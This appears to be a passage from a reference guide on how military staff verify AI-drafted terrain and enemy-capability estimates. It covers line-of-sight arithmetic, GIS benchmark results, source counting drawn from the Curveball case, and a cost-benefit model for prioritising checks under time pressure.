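A reviewer can check most of a fuel estimate with tables and a calculator. Checking a terrain estimate also requires a map, because nearly every statement in it is about what lies between places, how high it is, and whether a vehicle can cross it.

### What the estimate covers and the data it needs

The US Army describes terrain under five headings, and staffs also assess where vehicles can move. Several of these assessments depend on an elevation model, a grid of ground heights.

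| Part of the estimate | What it tells the commander | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and fields of fire | What troops can see from a position, and what their weapons can hit | Elevation model, heights of trees and buildings |
| Avenues of approach | Which routes are wide enough for a force of a given size | Elevation model, roads, obstacles |
| Key terrain | Which ground gives a marked advantage to whoever holds it | All the other data here, and both sides' plans |
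| Obstacles | What would stop, slow or divert a force | River surveys, bridge ratings, recent imagery |
| Cover and concealment | Where troops have protection from fire, and from view | Elevation model, vegetation, season, recent imagery |
| Vehicle movement | Where vehicles can leave the road | Slope, soil, vegetation, recent rain, bridge ratings |

Terrain data go out of date at different speeds. A hill will be the same height next year, but trees lose their leaves, a river can rise overnight and one strike can bring down a bridge. If a model writes only that a bridge can carry tanks, the reader can't tell whether the survey behind that claim is a week or ten years old.

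Staffs already present much of this material graphically, while a chatbot may return only paragraphs. The Lightning Press' *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield (IPB)* lists the usual staff products, including overlays that combine obstacles on one map, matrices of terrain effects, weather charts and tables of light conditions.

### Names, distances and slopes

Place names and coordinates are the easiest things to check, and every later check depends on them. Two villages can share a name, so the reviewer plots each coordinate and confirms that the named feature is there. The reviewer also needs to know which coordinate system each source uses, because the same coordinates can refer to points a hundred metres or more apart in different systems. In *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on geographic information systems (GIS), the software that stores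 and analyses map data. They warn that a mismatch between coordinate systems makes every later distance and area wrong without producing an error message.

Checking a distance takes a little arithmetic. A six-figure grid reference gives a position to within 100 metres, with three digits for the distance east and three for the distance north. From 312 455 to 336 487 is 2.4 kilometres east and 3.2 kilometres north, so the straight-line distance is √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4 kilometres. If the draft gave 363 instead of 336, the answer would be about 6 kilometres. An estimate of marching time needs the distance by road, which is usually longer than the straight-line distance.

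Slope is the rise divided by the horizontal distance. A track that climbs 60 metres over 400 has an average slope of 15%, but if the first 200 metres are flat, the rest has a slope of 30%, and a truck must be able to climb that steeper section. As with fuel, it is easy to confuse units, because a slope of 30 degrees is 58%. Software can also miscalculate slope if the elevation file gives positions in degrees and heights in metres and the positions are not converted. Experts found an error of this kind when they reviewed the model solutions that Claude Fable 5 had written for Pothuri and colleagues' test. The automated checks could not detect such errors.

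### Whether an observer can see the ford

A line of sight depends on all the ground between two points. For example, a draft may describe "clear observation" of a ford 4 kilometres from a hill. The observer on the hill is at 420 metres above sea level, the target at the ford is at 380 metres, and a ridge 2.5 kilometres from the observer rises to 405 metres.

The sight line falls 40 metres over 4 kilometres, or 10 metres per kilometre. Above the ridge its height is

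420 − 10 × 2.5 = 395 metres.

The ridge is 10 metres higher than that, so it blocks the view. The observer would have to climb to about 447 metres to see over it. From the original position, the observer could see only something standing at least 16 metres above the target.

A rationale might support the claim by pointing out that the observer is 40 metres higher than the ford, which is true and sounds like a good reason. But nobody can check the claim from the text if it leaves out the ridge's height.

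The check takes a few minutes with a contour map. If the contour lines are 20 metres apart, the ridge crosses the 400-metre line, which is above 395, so the reviewer doesn't need its exact height. But the map has to show heights. *Large Multi-modal Model Cartographic Map Comprehension for Textual Locality Georeferencing* (2025), which tested a model on finding described places on a map, notes that nobody can pick out a "low point in ridge" without contour lines or other altitude data.

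GIS software can check the whole sight line or map everything visible from the hill. The calculation needs the terrain heights, the observer's eye height and the target's height, and over long distances it should also allow for the Earth's curvature. Curvature raises the ridge in this example by only about 30 centimetres relative to the sight line, but it would raise a ridge halfway along a 20-kilometre line by nearly 8 metres.

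The size of the margin matters as much as whether the view is clear. If the ridge were 390 metres high, the line of sight would clear it by 5 metres, and a row of trees could block it. Coarse elevation models also tend to flatten narrow ridges, so a reviewer has more reason to doubt a view that is barely clear than one that is barely blocked.

The reviewer should also check where the heights came from, because a language model can supply them from memory. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated the elevation of 840 points across Austria. Both captured the overall pattern of the relief but underestimated the elevation of most of the country. If a model put the observer, the ridge and the target all 20 metres too low, the errors would cancel and the ridge would still block the view, but if it put only the ridge 15 metres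 too low, the view would appear clear. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer who has an elevation model has no reason to rely on a language model's memory.

### Where vehicles can go

Trafficability, meaning whether the ground will bear the vehicles that must cross it, takes more work to check because it combines several kinds of data. A soil map may show clay, but the clay's strength depends on how much rain has fallen. Each vehicle also churns up the ground, so a field that the first tank crosses may stop the twentieth. A wood that infantry can walk through may be too dense for trucks. A reviewer therefore needs data on the slope, soil, vegetation, recent rainfall, and number and weight of the vehicles, and may need an engineer to interpret it.

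Bridges are simpler to check if the rating is current. NATO armies give bridges and vehicles class numbers on the same scale, and a vehicle may normally cross if its number is no higher than the bridge's. Comparing the numbers takes seconds, but confirming that the bridge is still in the condition the survey recorded may take a new photograph or a visit.

Ground reconnaissance is the most demanding check. It takes hours, puts soldiers at risk and may show the enemy which crossing the battalion wants to use. It can also reveal hazards that no stored map layer contains, such as a soft river bank or a mined approach. But a patrol sees only a few places at one time, and rain that evening can change the conditions it found.

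### How well models handle maps and routes

We have not yet found a test that scores language models on line of sight or trafficability. The closest tests cover map questions, routes and general GIS work, and their results depend heavily on whether the models receive a map image, the underlying coordinates, or software for analysing those coordinates.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spatial Gap*, wrote 4,200 questions about real streets and buildings in six cities, such as whether two areas touch or how far apart two features are. They gave nine models the same scenes as map images and as coordinates. The paper describes no GIS tools for the models to use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 96.4% correctly from coordinates and 60.6% from images. Strict marking explains part of the gap, since distances had to be correct to within a metre, which is hard to read off an image. But when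 Astra could choose from four options, it still scored 96.6% from coordinates and 73.1% from images.

A staff that asks a model about a map should therefore supply the coordinates, not just a screenshot. Even with coordinates, the staff should check the model's measurements, because the nine models averaged only 38.6% on them. The scenes also had no elevation data, so Astra's high score is weak evidence of how well it handles hills.

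Supplying both forms gave mixed results. Astra did slightly worse with both than with coordinates alone, while the open model Kimi K3 rose from 89.5% to 92.9%. *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines* (2026) tested 22 models on maps that shade regions according to a statistic and found a clearer benefit, with the models doing best when they had both the data and the map. An image may help more with recognising a pattern across regions than with measuring a distance.

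*MapReason-OSM* (Venkatanarayanan and Isaac, 2026) tested seven models on pictures of street maps, without tools. The models were good at tracing a permitted route through a required junction. They did little better than guessing when choosing the site with the shortest total road distance to several points, as a staff does when it places a fuel point. The test excluded every case in which the site that looked nearest was the right one, so the models might do better on ordinary site choices. The models also changed their answers when the same map appeared at a different zoom. Even for the most consistent model, agreement between the two versions averaged about 73%. Repeating a question at another zoom is therefore a quick check for a reviewer, although two matching answers can both be wrong.

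In *FRIEDA* (2025), people scored more than twice as high as the best of 11 models on questions that took several steps to answer from map images.

Tools let a model calculate what it would otherwise judge by eye. Pothuri and colleagues gave six models 128 GIS tools and 349 tasks adapted from questions professionals had asked on an online forum. An answer counted only if the output file matched the correct one within a set tolerance. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) measured how often agents chose the right settings for each tool, such as the coordinate system or a distance threshold. *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (2026) tested environmental analysis with 16 tools, and *GISclaw* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own Python code for mapping.

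| Test | Task | GIS tools | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FRIEDA* | Multi-step questions about map images | None reported | Under 40% |
| Venkatanarayanan and Isaac | Permitted route on a street map | None | 98% |
| Venkatanarayanan and Isaac | Best site by road distance | None | 21% |
| Ren and colleagues | Spatial questions, from coordinates | None reported | 96.4% |
| Ren and colleagues | The same questions, from map images | None reported | 60.6% |
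| *GeoAgentBench* | Correct tool settings | Yes | 43.0% |
| *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* | Environmental analysis | 16 | 60.8% |
| Pothuri and colleagues | All GIS tasks | 128 | 32.7% |
| Pothuri and colleagues | Terrain and water-flow tasks | 128 | 28.6% |
| *GISclaw* | Textbook and tutorial GIS tasks | Python libraries | 97% |

The scores of agents with tools vary so much partly because the tests differ in difficulty and marking. *GISclaw* used GeoAnalystBench, which has 50 tasks and, as Pothuri and colleagues point out, no correct output file to compare an answer with. Pothuri and colleagues' own tasks needed almost 12 steps on average. Some of those tasks may be faulty, since about 14% of the failed runs they analysed came from tasks that all six models failed in the same way. They also ran their test in July 2026 without GPT-6 Astra, so 32.7% may understate what the newest models can do.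 Better tools might also raise scores. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026) raised one model's success rate in specialist scientific software from 41.4% to 58.6% by replacing a human-designed interface with an AI-developed one.

The terrain failures in Pothuri and colleagues' test are the most relevant to a reviewer. Long terrain calculations usually finished but gave results just outside the tolerance. Such results look normal, and whether the error matters depends on the question. A 3-metre elevation error makes no difference if a ridge blocks the view by 10 metres, but it can reverse the answer if the margin is 2 metres. Across all the tasks, agents more often skipped a step or did steps in the wrong order than entered a bad setting. A common example was calculating slopes from an elevation grid before changing the grid's resolution. A reviewer should therefore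 ask for the list of operations as well as the result.

### Why a paragraph is weak evidence about terrain

An elevation model with a height every 30 metres has more than 130 heights along the 4 kilometres to the ford. That is too many to list in a paragraph, so the AI's written rationale gives only a few, and the reader can't tell whether it left out the one that matters. A cross-section shows them all, so the reader can see the ridge rising through the sight line.

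A map overlay does the same for a whole area. GIS software can shade the ground the observer can see and leave the hidden ground plain, and it works offline if the maps are stored locally. Each layer should carry its source and date. For example, the overlay for the ford might combine a 2019 elevation model, a 1995 soil map, a bridge survey from March, yesterday's imagery and rainfall up to this morning. An officer who remembers that the river flooded in April can then see that the bridge survey is too old, which would not be clear from a paragraph stating only that the bridge can carry tanks.

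The software should calculate the overlay from the data, because a language model can draw a neat map that is wrong. Ren and colleagues also asked models to move or reshape features to meet a requirement, such as placing a building a certain distance from a road. Astra succeeded 97.6% of the time when it worked from coordinates but only 44.8% when it had to draw the result on a map image. The researchers scored the two versions differently, so the gap does not show exactly how much drawing on the image lowered Astra's success rate. Models could also recognise a relation without reliably producing it. Working from coordinates, the nine models on average recognised touching shapes 92.7% of the time but made shapes touch in only 28.8% of attempts.

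In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted more wrong exits with written directions than with a highlighted path. An officer reading about a sight line also has to trace the words on a map. But the mazes showed every wall in its true place, while a map may flatten a ridge or show a bridge that has since fallen. An overlay based on such a map would make a wrong answer look right. Officers also have more practice with grid references than the volunteers had with lists of turns, so a written explanation may slow them down less.

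The comparison is weakest for key terrain. An overlay can show that a crossroads joins three valleys, but whether the battalion needs to hold it depends on which valley the enemy intends to use.

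## Checking an estimate of enemy capability

A staff can send a patrol to look at a ford, but it can't go and count the enemy's tanks, so it learns about the enemy mostly from reports, such as aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages and prisoners' accounts. Checking an estimate of enemy capability means checking those reports, which the reviewing officer may not have permission to read.

### What the estimate claims

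Suppose a model drafts the following for a brigade defending a river. The details are fictitious.

> An enemy tank battalion is in the forest north of the river. It has 32 tanks, of which 24 are fit to fight. Three reports place bridging trucks with the battalion. It could cross the river within 12 hours of receiving an order, and an attack across the river is likely.

The draft makes claims about the enemy's strength (a battalion with 32 tanks), equipment (the bridging trucks), readiness (24 tanks fit to fight) and capability (a crossing within 12 hours). The final clause is about intention, which is separate from capability because the enemy may be able to cross but not intend to.

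Most of these claims are less certain than they sound. The count of 32 tanks might come from a photograph in which a good decoy looks like a tank. The figure of 24 might come from a deserter who said that a quarter of the tanks lacked parts, and if he had said half, it would be 16. The 12-hour estimate depends on the bridging trucks existing. Without them, the battalion may be unable to get its tanks across.

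The brigade's staff can't check its estimate of the enemy against the facts when it makes the plan, and it may never be able to. A staff can find out within a day how much fuel its own tanks burned. But if no attack comes, it may not know whether the enemy lacked the bridges or chose not to use them. In the maze and exam experiments, the researchers knew which answers were wrong, so they could count the errors that people missed. A headquarters can rarely do that with its enemy estimates, so it can't easily learn how good its reviewers are at catching errors.

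### Reports that the reviewer may not open

To read a classified report, an officer must have a security clearance at its level and must also need the information for their work, a requirement known as need-to-know. Agencies keep their most sensitive material in compartments, which are open only to people on an access list. Some reports are under originator control, which means a recipient must get the producing agency's permission before passing them on. Secret and top secret material is also on separate computer networks, so an officer with every permission may still have no terminal nearby on which to read the report.

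These restrictions protect people. In early 2003, CIA officers warned that the family one Iraqi informant had left in Iraq would be killed if his identity became known.

A reviewer without access to the reports behind a claim cannot check it, however much time they have. Another half hour would help an officer check a fuel estimate, but it would not help one who doubts the claim about bridging trucks, unless they used it to find someone allowed to read the reports. A cleared analyst might check the same claim in five minutes. When planning reviews, a staff should therefore record who can do each check as well as how long it takes.

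The reviewer can still read the rationale and judge whether it is consistent and plausible. US analysts applied much the same test to the Iraqi informant and found his account consistent and plausible.

### The source known as Curveball

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement on a major question, which stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. The agencies changed their view largely because a chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, described mobile factories for making biological agents.

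An official commission later investigated the failure. Citing the commission's report, the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* says that Germany's intelligence service controlled Curveball and passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the CIA question him. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, adds that they also refused to certify his information or release the original transcripts. The only American who had seen him, a defence official, came away with doubts.

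The unit that circulated the reports did not try to validate him. It saw its job as passing the reports on and left validation to the analysts who read them. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent, technically plausible and credible for someone with the access he claimed. His descriptions were detailed, and US contractors who reproduced his design found that it worked, which showed that such a factory was possible but not that Iraq had built one.

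The analysts did have some outside evidence. Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. The analysts set this aside, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to deceive US intelligence.

Readers of the estimate could not see how narrow its basis was. It attributed its claim about mobile factories to multiple sources, but the three sources other than Curveball had supplied only one report each. One of them later took back his account. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned that another was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, and analysts used the report again. The estimate also called Curveball "credible", by which the agencies apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible. An ordinary reader would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

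Some CIA officers objected. At a meeting in December 2002, one argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described. The analyst who defended Curveball knew the case best, and her view prevailed. Another officer said that a German representative had told him Curveball might be a fabricator. The officer had thought little of it at the time because he assumed that other sources supported the claim. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used Curveball's information in a speech to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The commission found no evidence that these warnings had reached Powell, though the people involved disagree about how far up the CIA they went.

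After the invasion, investigators found no mobile factories. Travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq during the time he claimed to have worked on them, which convinced most analysts that he had made up his story. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports.

The case involved human analysts and a question of national policy, so we can't infer much from it about how often a brigade's enemy estimate is wrong. It does show that some checks didn't need access to the source. Only someone with access to Curveball could question him, but any analyst who saw the images could have given the wall more weight, and the analysts who wrote the estimate could have told readers that nearly all the reports came from one man.

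### Counting sources instead of reports

The number of sources can matter more than the number of reports. Return to the three reports of bridging trucks. Suppose the reviewer would have put the chance that the trucks are there at one in four before reading any reports, which means odds of 1 to 3. Suppose too that each report is three times as likely to appear if the trucks are there as if they aren't. Every independent report then multiplies the odds by three:

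odds after *n* independent reports = 1/3 × 3ⁿ.

With three independent reports, the odds are 1/3 × 27 = 9, or 9 to 1, so the probability is 90%. If all three reports repeat one deserter's account, the second and third add no evidence, so the odds are 1/3 × 3 = 1, or 1 to 1, and the probability is 50%.

The error grows with the number of reports. If a reviewer wrongly treated ten reports from one source as independent, the odds would come out at almost 20,000 to 1, although that source's word would justify only even odds. If the source is a fabricator who would tell the same story whether or not the trucks existed, the probability should stay at 25%.

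These figures are simplified. Nobody knows that a report is exactly three times likelier when a claim is true, and a later report from the same person can add evidence if it includes a detail that the staff can test. But the gap between 90% and 50% comes from counting the same evidence more than once, not from the choice of three.

Often the reviewer won't know whether the reports share a source. Suppose that before reading them, the reviewer thought one common source and three separate sources equally likely. If a source would report the trucks 60% of the time when they are there and 20% of the time when they aren't, the probability that the trucks are there is about 57%. This is lower than 70%, the midpoint of the two results, because the agreement between the reports makes a common source more likely. Copies of one account always match, but separate sources often disagree.

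Britain's assessments of Iraq also relied heavily on a few people. According to the UK's Iraq Inquiry, an earlier review had found that two main sources supplied more than 80% of the human intelligence reports that materially influenced British assessments of Iraqi deception and concealment. The US commission warned that allied services can make the problem worse by sharing reports without identifying their sources. Each service may then cite the others as confirmation when all are relying on the same person.

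### What US standards require and what the reader sees

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has rules that address several of these problems. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to distinguish reported information from their assumptions and judgements, and to explain what follows if an assumption is wrong. They must also consider plausible alternatives and acknowledge significant information that goes against their conclusion. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, ODNI reapproved these rules in June 2023.

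The directive also has a scale that defines words such as "likely". The table applies that scale to the bridging trucks, using the same assumptions as before.

| Term | Probability | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | – |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | – |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | No reports (25%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Three reports from one source (50%) |
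| Likely | 55–80% | Three reports from two sources (75%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Three reports from three sources (90%) |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Four reports from four sources (96%) |

A confidence level describes how good the analyst's evidence and reasoning are, not how likely the event is. An analyst might think an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one deserter's account. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers may confuse them.

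Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote should refer to the most original suitable source, and it identifies who produced the report, when it came out and how to find it. A source descriptor, in the text or the endnote, describes things like the source's access, motives and possible bias. ODNI also strongly encourages, but doesn't require, a summary of all the sourcing that explains which sources matter most and where they support or contradict one another. Such a summary could have shown readers of the Iraq estimate how much of it depended on Curveball.

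A reader of the finished product therefore sees a description of the evidence, not the evidence itself. Analysts can omit details that would raise an endnote's classification above that of the main text, provided that someone on an authorised system can still find the source. An agency may alter or remove the sourcing in copies for readers with lower clearances. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) also calls for "tearlines", passages written at the lowest classification that still protects the source. Readers who are less able to open the source reports may thus also get less information about where those reports came from.

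In a crisis or a fast-moving operation, an agency may also send out a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. The brigade's battle may be over by then. The rules cover only product types that intelligence agencies have designated, which may not include a brigade's running estimate, but a brigade can still copy the format.

### Drafts from open sources

The military's general chatbots are not cleared for secret reports, so an enemy estimate drafted on an unclassified network has to come from news articles, commercial satellite images, social media and what the model learned in training. The reviewer can open the public sources, so a check that would be impossible if those sources were closed takes minutes or hours.

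Twenty articles about an enemy's new bridging trucks may all go back to one statement by its defence ministry, which might want its opponents to believe it. The reviewer has to follow the links back to the person or photograph the claim started from. If the model produced a figure from its training data, there is no link to follow, and the reviewer should treat the figure as unsourced until they find it elsewhere. In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it also covers services that use AI, and MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* specifically mentions generative AI tools.

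A draft based on open sources may also be wrong because the better evidence is secret. An intelligence officer might know from a classified report that the trucks left yesterday. The officer can reject the draft but can't type the reason into an unclassified chatbot or explain it to a colleague without access to the report. The colleague sees only that the officer rejected a draft whose sources all appear to support it.

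### Drafts from classified reports

A model on a classified network can search classified reports, but its reader may not have permission to open all of them. If the system limits the model to reports the reader is allowed to open, the reader can check every citation. But the draft will then leave out anything in compartments closed to the reader, and the model cannot flag what is missing, so the reader will not know either.

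If the model has access to more data than the reader does, the reader may not be allowed to see the draft. Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the output of a model that could reveal classified data normally takes the highest classification and tightest restrictions of all the data the model has been exposed to. Staff can apply different markings where classification guidance allows it. Someone may therefore have to remove details from the draft before the reader can see it. The reader then sees "three reports place bridging trucks with the battalion" and can't tell whether the three reports came from separate sources or the same one.

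The same directive keeps intelligence personnel responsible for analysis that they base on AI. It also requires that they be able to challenge and reject an AI's recommendations, and that recipients normally be told when AI has substantially influenced the information they receive. This disclosure helps readers know to be careful, but it doesn't identify which claim is wrong. An officer with the authority to reject a draft may therefore still lack the evidence to justify rejecting it.

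### Checks that work without access

A reviewer who can't open the reports can still ask where each one came from. If the draft has endnotes, comparing their identifiers will show whether the model has cited the same report twice. Reports with different identifiers can still share a source, as Curveball's account appeared in almost 100 separate reports. Source descriptors may help, for example if two reports both describe their source as a deserter from the same company. If nothing shows that the reports are independent, the reviewer should count them as one source, which lowers the estimate for the bridging trucks from "very likely" to a roughly even chance.

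Looking for evidence against the claim is also possible without the original reports. The reviewer asks what the staff should be able to see if the trucks are there, such as fresh tracks leading to the river, and then whether anyone has looked. Suppose the chance is 50% and a drone searches the forest with a 60% probability of finding the trucks if they are present. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to 29%:

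0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29.

If the enemy is good at hiding trucks, an empty search should carry less weight. If the drone had only a 10% probability of finding them, the chance that they are there would fall only to 47%. But an empty search can't count as evidence for the trucks, however well the enemy hides them. The commission found that analysts of Iraq's weapons had made almost that mistake when they attributed missing evidence to Iraqi deception and, in effect, demanded proof that the weapons did not exist.

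Someone with access can often answer a yes-or-no question without disclosing the report. The reviewer might ask an intelligence officer:

- Do these three reports come from the same person?
- Has anyone withdrawn or corrected any of them?
- Have you seen a report that contradicts them?

Under the earlier assumptions, the answer to the first question alone could lower the probability from 90% to 50%. Even a yes or no may be classified, so the reviewer has to ask on a suitable network and accept that the officer may refuse to answer. The wording also matters, because "Is the source credible?" would have got a misleading yes about Curveball, while "Has anyone from our side been able to question him?" would have exposed the problem.

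It also helps to ask how the evidence was collected. Before the Iraq war, satellite images showed more activity at ammunition depots, and analysts took it as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They didn't know how much more often the satellites were photographing those depots, and some of the apparent increase may have come from the extra pictures.

The reviewer can also check whether each claim in the draft accounts for the uncertainty in the claims it rests on. For instance, there may be a 50% chance that the battalion has the bridging trucks it needs to cross the river, and a 70% chance that it would attack if it had them. The chance of an attack across the river is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, which is "unlikely" on ODNI's scale, but the draft uses "likely". The commission called this fault layering, and found it between subjects as well as within them. For example, a senior analyst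 said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq didn't have much of a chemical weapons programme, until Curveball's claims about biological weapons turned them away from that view.

Finally, the reviewer can replace single figures with ranges and state how good the evidence is. A corrected draft might read:

> Between 16 and 28 of the battalion's tanks are probably fit to fight. There is a roughly even chance that the battalion has the bridging trucks it needs to cross the river. An attack across the river is unlikely. Confidence in these judgements is low because all three reports of the trucks may repeat one deserter's account. A photograph of the trucks would raise the estimated likelihood of an attack.

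The commander can now see that the assessed threat of a crossing may depend on one deserter's account, and can decide whether to send another drone. The reviewer has learned nothing new about the enemy, and the range for the tanks is still a judgement that another officer might dispute.

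## Deciding which estimates to check when time is short

A reviewer can redo the multiplication in a fuel estimate in a minute, but finding out whether the enemy has bridging trucks may take most of a day. When several drafts arrive a few hours before the commander must decide, the staff has to leave something unchecked. Starting with whatever is easiest to check, or with whatever would do the most damage if wrong, can waste the time available.

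### When a check is worth its time

The rule below is this reference's own simplified model, not Army doctrine or an experimental result. A check pays when

chance of error × detection rate × loss > checking cost.

The loss is the harm to the unit from acting on a wrong estimate, measured in hours so that it can be compared with the reviewer's time. Dividing the left side by the checking time gives the gain per hour, and a staff short of time starts with the check with the highest gain per hour. The figures in this example are invented, and every estimate has a 10% chance of being wrong.

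| Estimate | Detection rate | Loss if wrong | Checking cost | Expected loss avoided | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.8 | 100 hours | 0.5 hours | 8 hours | 16 |
| Terrain | 0.7 | 100 hours | 3 hours | 7 hours | 2.3 |
| Enemy | 0.3 | 1,000 hours | 15 hours | 30 hours | 2 |

All three checks are expected to save more time than they take, but a staff with 3.5 hours can complete only the logistics and terrain checks, which together avoid an expected loss of 15 hours. If the staff started with the enemy estimate because an error there would be the worst, it would run out of time before finishing a quarter of that check.

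The logistics check would still rank ahead of the terrain check even if only 1.5% of logistics estimates were wrong. The order of the terrain and enemy checks is much less certain, because they would tie if the enemy check caught 35% of errors instead of 30%, and nobody knows detection rates that precisely.

Ranking by gain per hour can also go wrong when one check takes much longer than the others. With 15 hours, a staff following the ranking would do the two shorter checks first and have 11.5 hours left, which is too few for the enemy check. Doing only the enemy check would avoid twice as much expected loss. With only a few checks to choose from, comparing the combinations that fit in the available time is safer.

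Hours are a crude measure of casualties or a lost battle, but the ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the losses. The commander therefore needs to judge only how much worse a wrong enemy estimate would be than a wrong fuel estimate.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a similar choice mathematically. In its model, a worker can do a task alone, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The model also accounts for the time needed to redo the task after the worker finds an error, and for the chance that the new answer is wrong too. Suppose redoing the terrain estimate takes four hours and gives the right answer nine times in ten. The check is then worth 0.1 × 0.7 × (0.9 × 100 − 4), or about 6 hours instead of 7, which is still twice the time it takes.

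Huang and colleagues also assume that checkers find the most obvious errors in the first minutes and fewer errors later. A small part of a long check may therefore gain more per hour than the whole check. If a ten-minute question to a cleared analyst exposed just 5% of wrong enemy estimates, it would gain 30 hours per hour spent, nearly twice as much as the logistics check.

### The risk that remains

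The logistics and terrain checks reduce the expected loss on those two estimates from 20 hours to 5. The enemy estimate still has an expected loss of 100 hours. Even the full 15-hour check would reduce that only to 70, because it misses seven errors in ten.

The commander can reduce this risk without more review, for example by keeping a reserve, a force that stays uncommitted until it is needed. If a reserve halved the damage from a wrong enemy estimate, the expected loss would fall to 50 hours, a bigger reduction than the check offers. But troops held in reserve aren't available for the main attack or defence.

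Giving a range uses fewer resources. If the estimate says that 16 to 28 enemy tanks are fit to fight, the staff can test whether the plan would still work against 28. Collecting more information, such as by flying another drone over the forest, can lower the chance of error itself, and it takes the drone crew's time instead of the reviewer's. The staff also needs to tell the commander that nobody has checked the estimate, or the commander may see no reason for any of these precautions.

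### How a persuasive rationale can stop a check

Nobody knows the true chance of error in a particular draft, so reviewers act on what they believe it to be. Suppose a convincing rationale for the terrain estimate leads the reviewer to lower that figure from 10% to 2%, but doesn't make an error easier to find. The check now appears to save 0.02 × 0.7 × 100 = 1.4 hours and takes 3, so the reviewer skips it. If the true chance is still 10%, the check would have avoided 7 hours of expected loss, and skipping it leaves the unit 4 hours worse off on average.

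A reviewer who trusts the model too much will first drop the checks that take the longest. The enemy check no longer seems worthwhile when the reviewer believes the chance of error is below 5%, and the terrain check when it is below about 4.3%. The logistics check seems worthwhile until the reviewer believes that fewer than 0.6% of logistics estimates are wrong. A staff could therefore keep checking its fuel figures carefully and believe it was reviewing the model's work well, while accepting the other estimates unread.

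A good rationale can be evidence that an estimate is right, but it justifies lowering the chance of error from 10% to 2% only if right estimates are more than five times as likely as wrong ones to come with a convincing rationale. If officers accepted 74% of right estimates and 58% of wrong ones, the rates Palod and colleagues found for one-sided arguments, an officer's acceptance would lower the chance of error only from 10% to about 8%. Officers who know the terrain may judge better than that, but they would have to judge much better to reach 2%.

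The same rationale would do less harm if it also made the check quicker. If it named the ridge that might block the view and gave the ridge's height from a dated map, the terrain check might take one hour. Even a reviewer who believed the 2% figure would then have reason to do the check, because its expected benefit of 1.4 hours would exceed the hour it took.

### Comparing checking with production

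A staff can also decide in advance which estimates to give a model by dividing the time needed to check each estimate by the time needed to produce it. The production times below are invented too.

| Estimate | Checking cost | Production cost | Ratio | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.5 hours | 4 hours | 0.13 | Have the model draft it, then check |
| Terrain | 3 hours | 4 hours | 0.75 | Recompute it from the original data |
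| Enemy | 15 hours | 12 hours | 1.25 | Do not delegate it |

Checking a draft saves most of the work when it takes much less time than recomputing the estimate. If checking takes almost as long, recomputing adds little time and can serve as an independent check. If recomputing the terrain estimate raised the detection rate from 0.7 to 0.9, the extra hour would avoid another 2 hours of expected loss. A staff with only 3.5 hours would have time only for the logistics check and the ordinary terrain check.

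The ratio can exceed one because an analyst who writes an enemy estimate reads the reports along the way. Someone who reviews a model's draft has to find and read the same reports, and also work out how the model used them. The ratio would be lower if a cleared analyst did the checking. The staff can still give the model narrower jobs, such as sorting reports by date.

A low ratio isn't enough if the check finds few errors. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases alone and with an AI's help. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time but fully matched the expert diagnoses in 15 cases (39.5%), down from 17 (44.7%). Huang and colleagues infer that checking the AI took about 62% as long as working alone and caught only about 9% of its errors. The detection rate is very fragile because it rests on a single extra case, since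 the AI alone got 14 cases right and the two together got 15.

### Planning deadlines

US Army staffs plan by the one-third, two-thirds rule. A headquarters uses no more than a third of the time before an operation for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinate units, which must make their own plans.

If a brigade receives its mission 24 hours before the operation starts, it has 8 hours to plan. A battalion below it then has a third of the remaining 16 hours, or 5 hours and 20 minutes. The 3.5 hours of checking in the example would take up about two thirds of that, so a battalion would have to do it while other officers kept planning. The 15-hour enemy check would fit into the brigade's 8 hours only if several analysts divided it. One analyst working alone would have enough time only if the brigade received its mission 45 hours before the operation.

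The deadline changes both sides of the rule. If the brigade overruns by an hour to finish a check, every battalion loses an hour of its own planning, in addition to the time the reviewer spends. The benefit of a check also shrinks as planning goes on. Correcting a fuel error during mission analysis may mean changing one table, but once the orders have gone out, it may mean rerouting trucks that are already moving. It therefore helps to check each estimate as soon as it is drafted, even if others are unfinished.

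### How people use AI advice under time pressure
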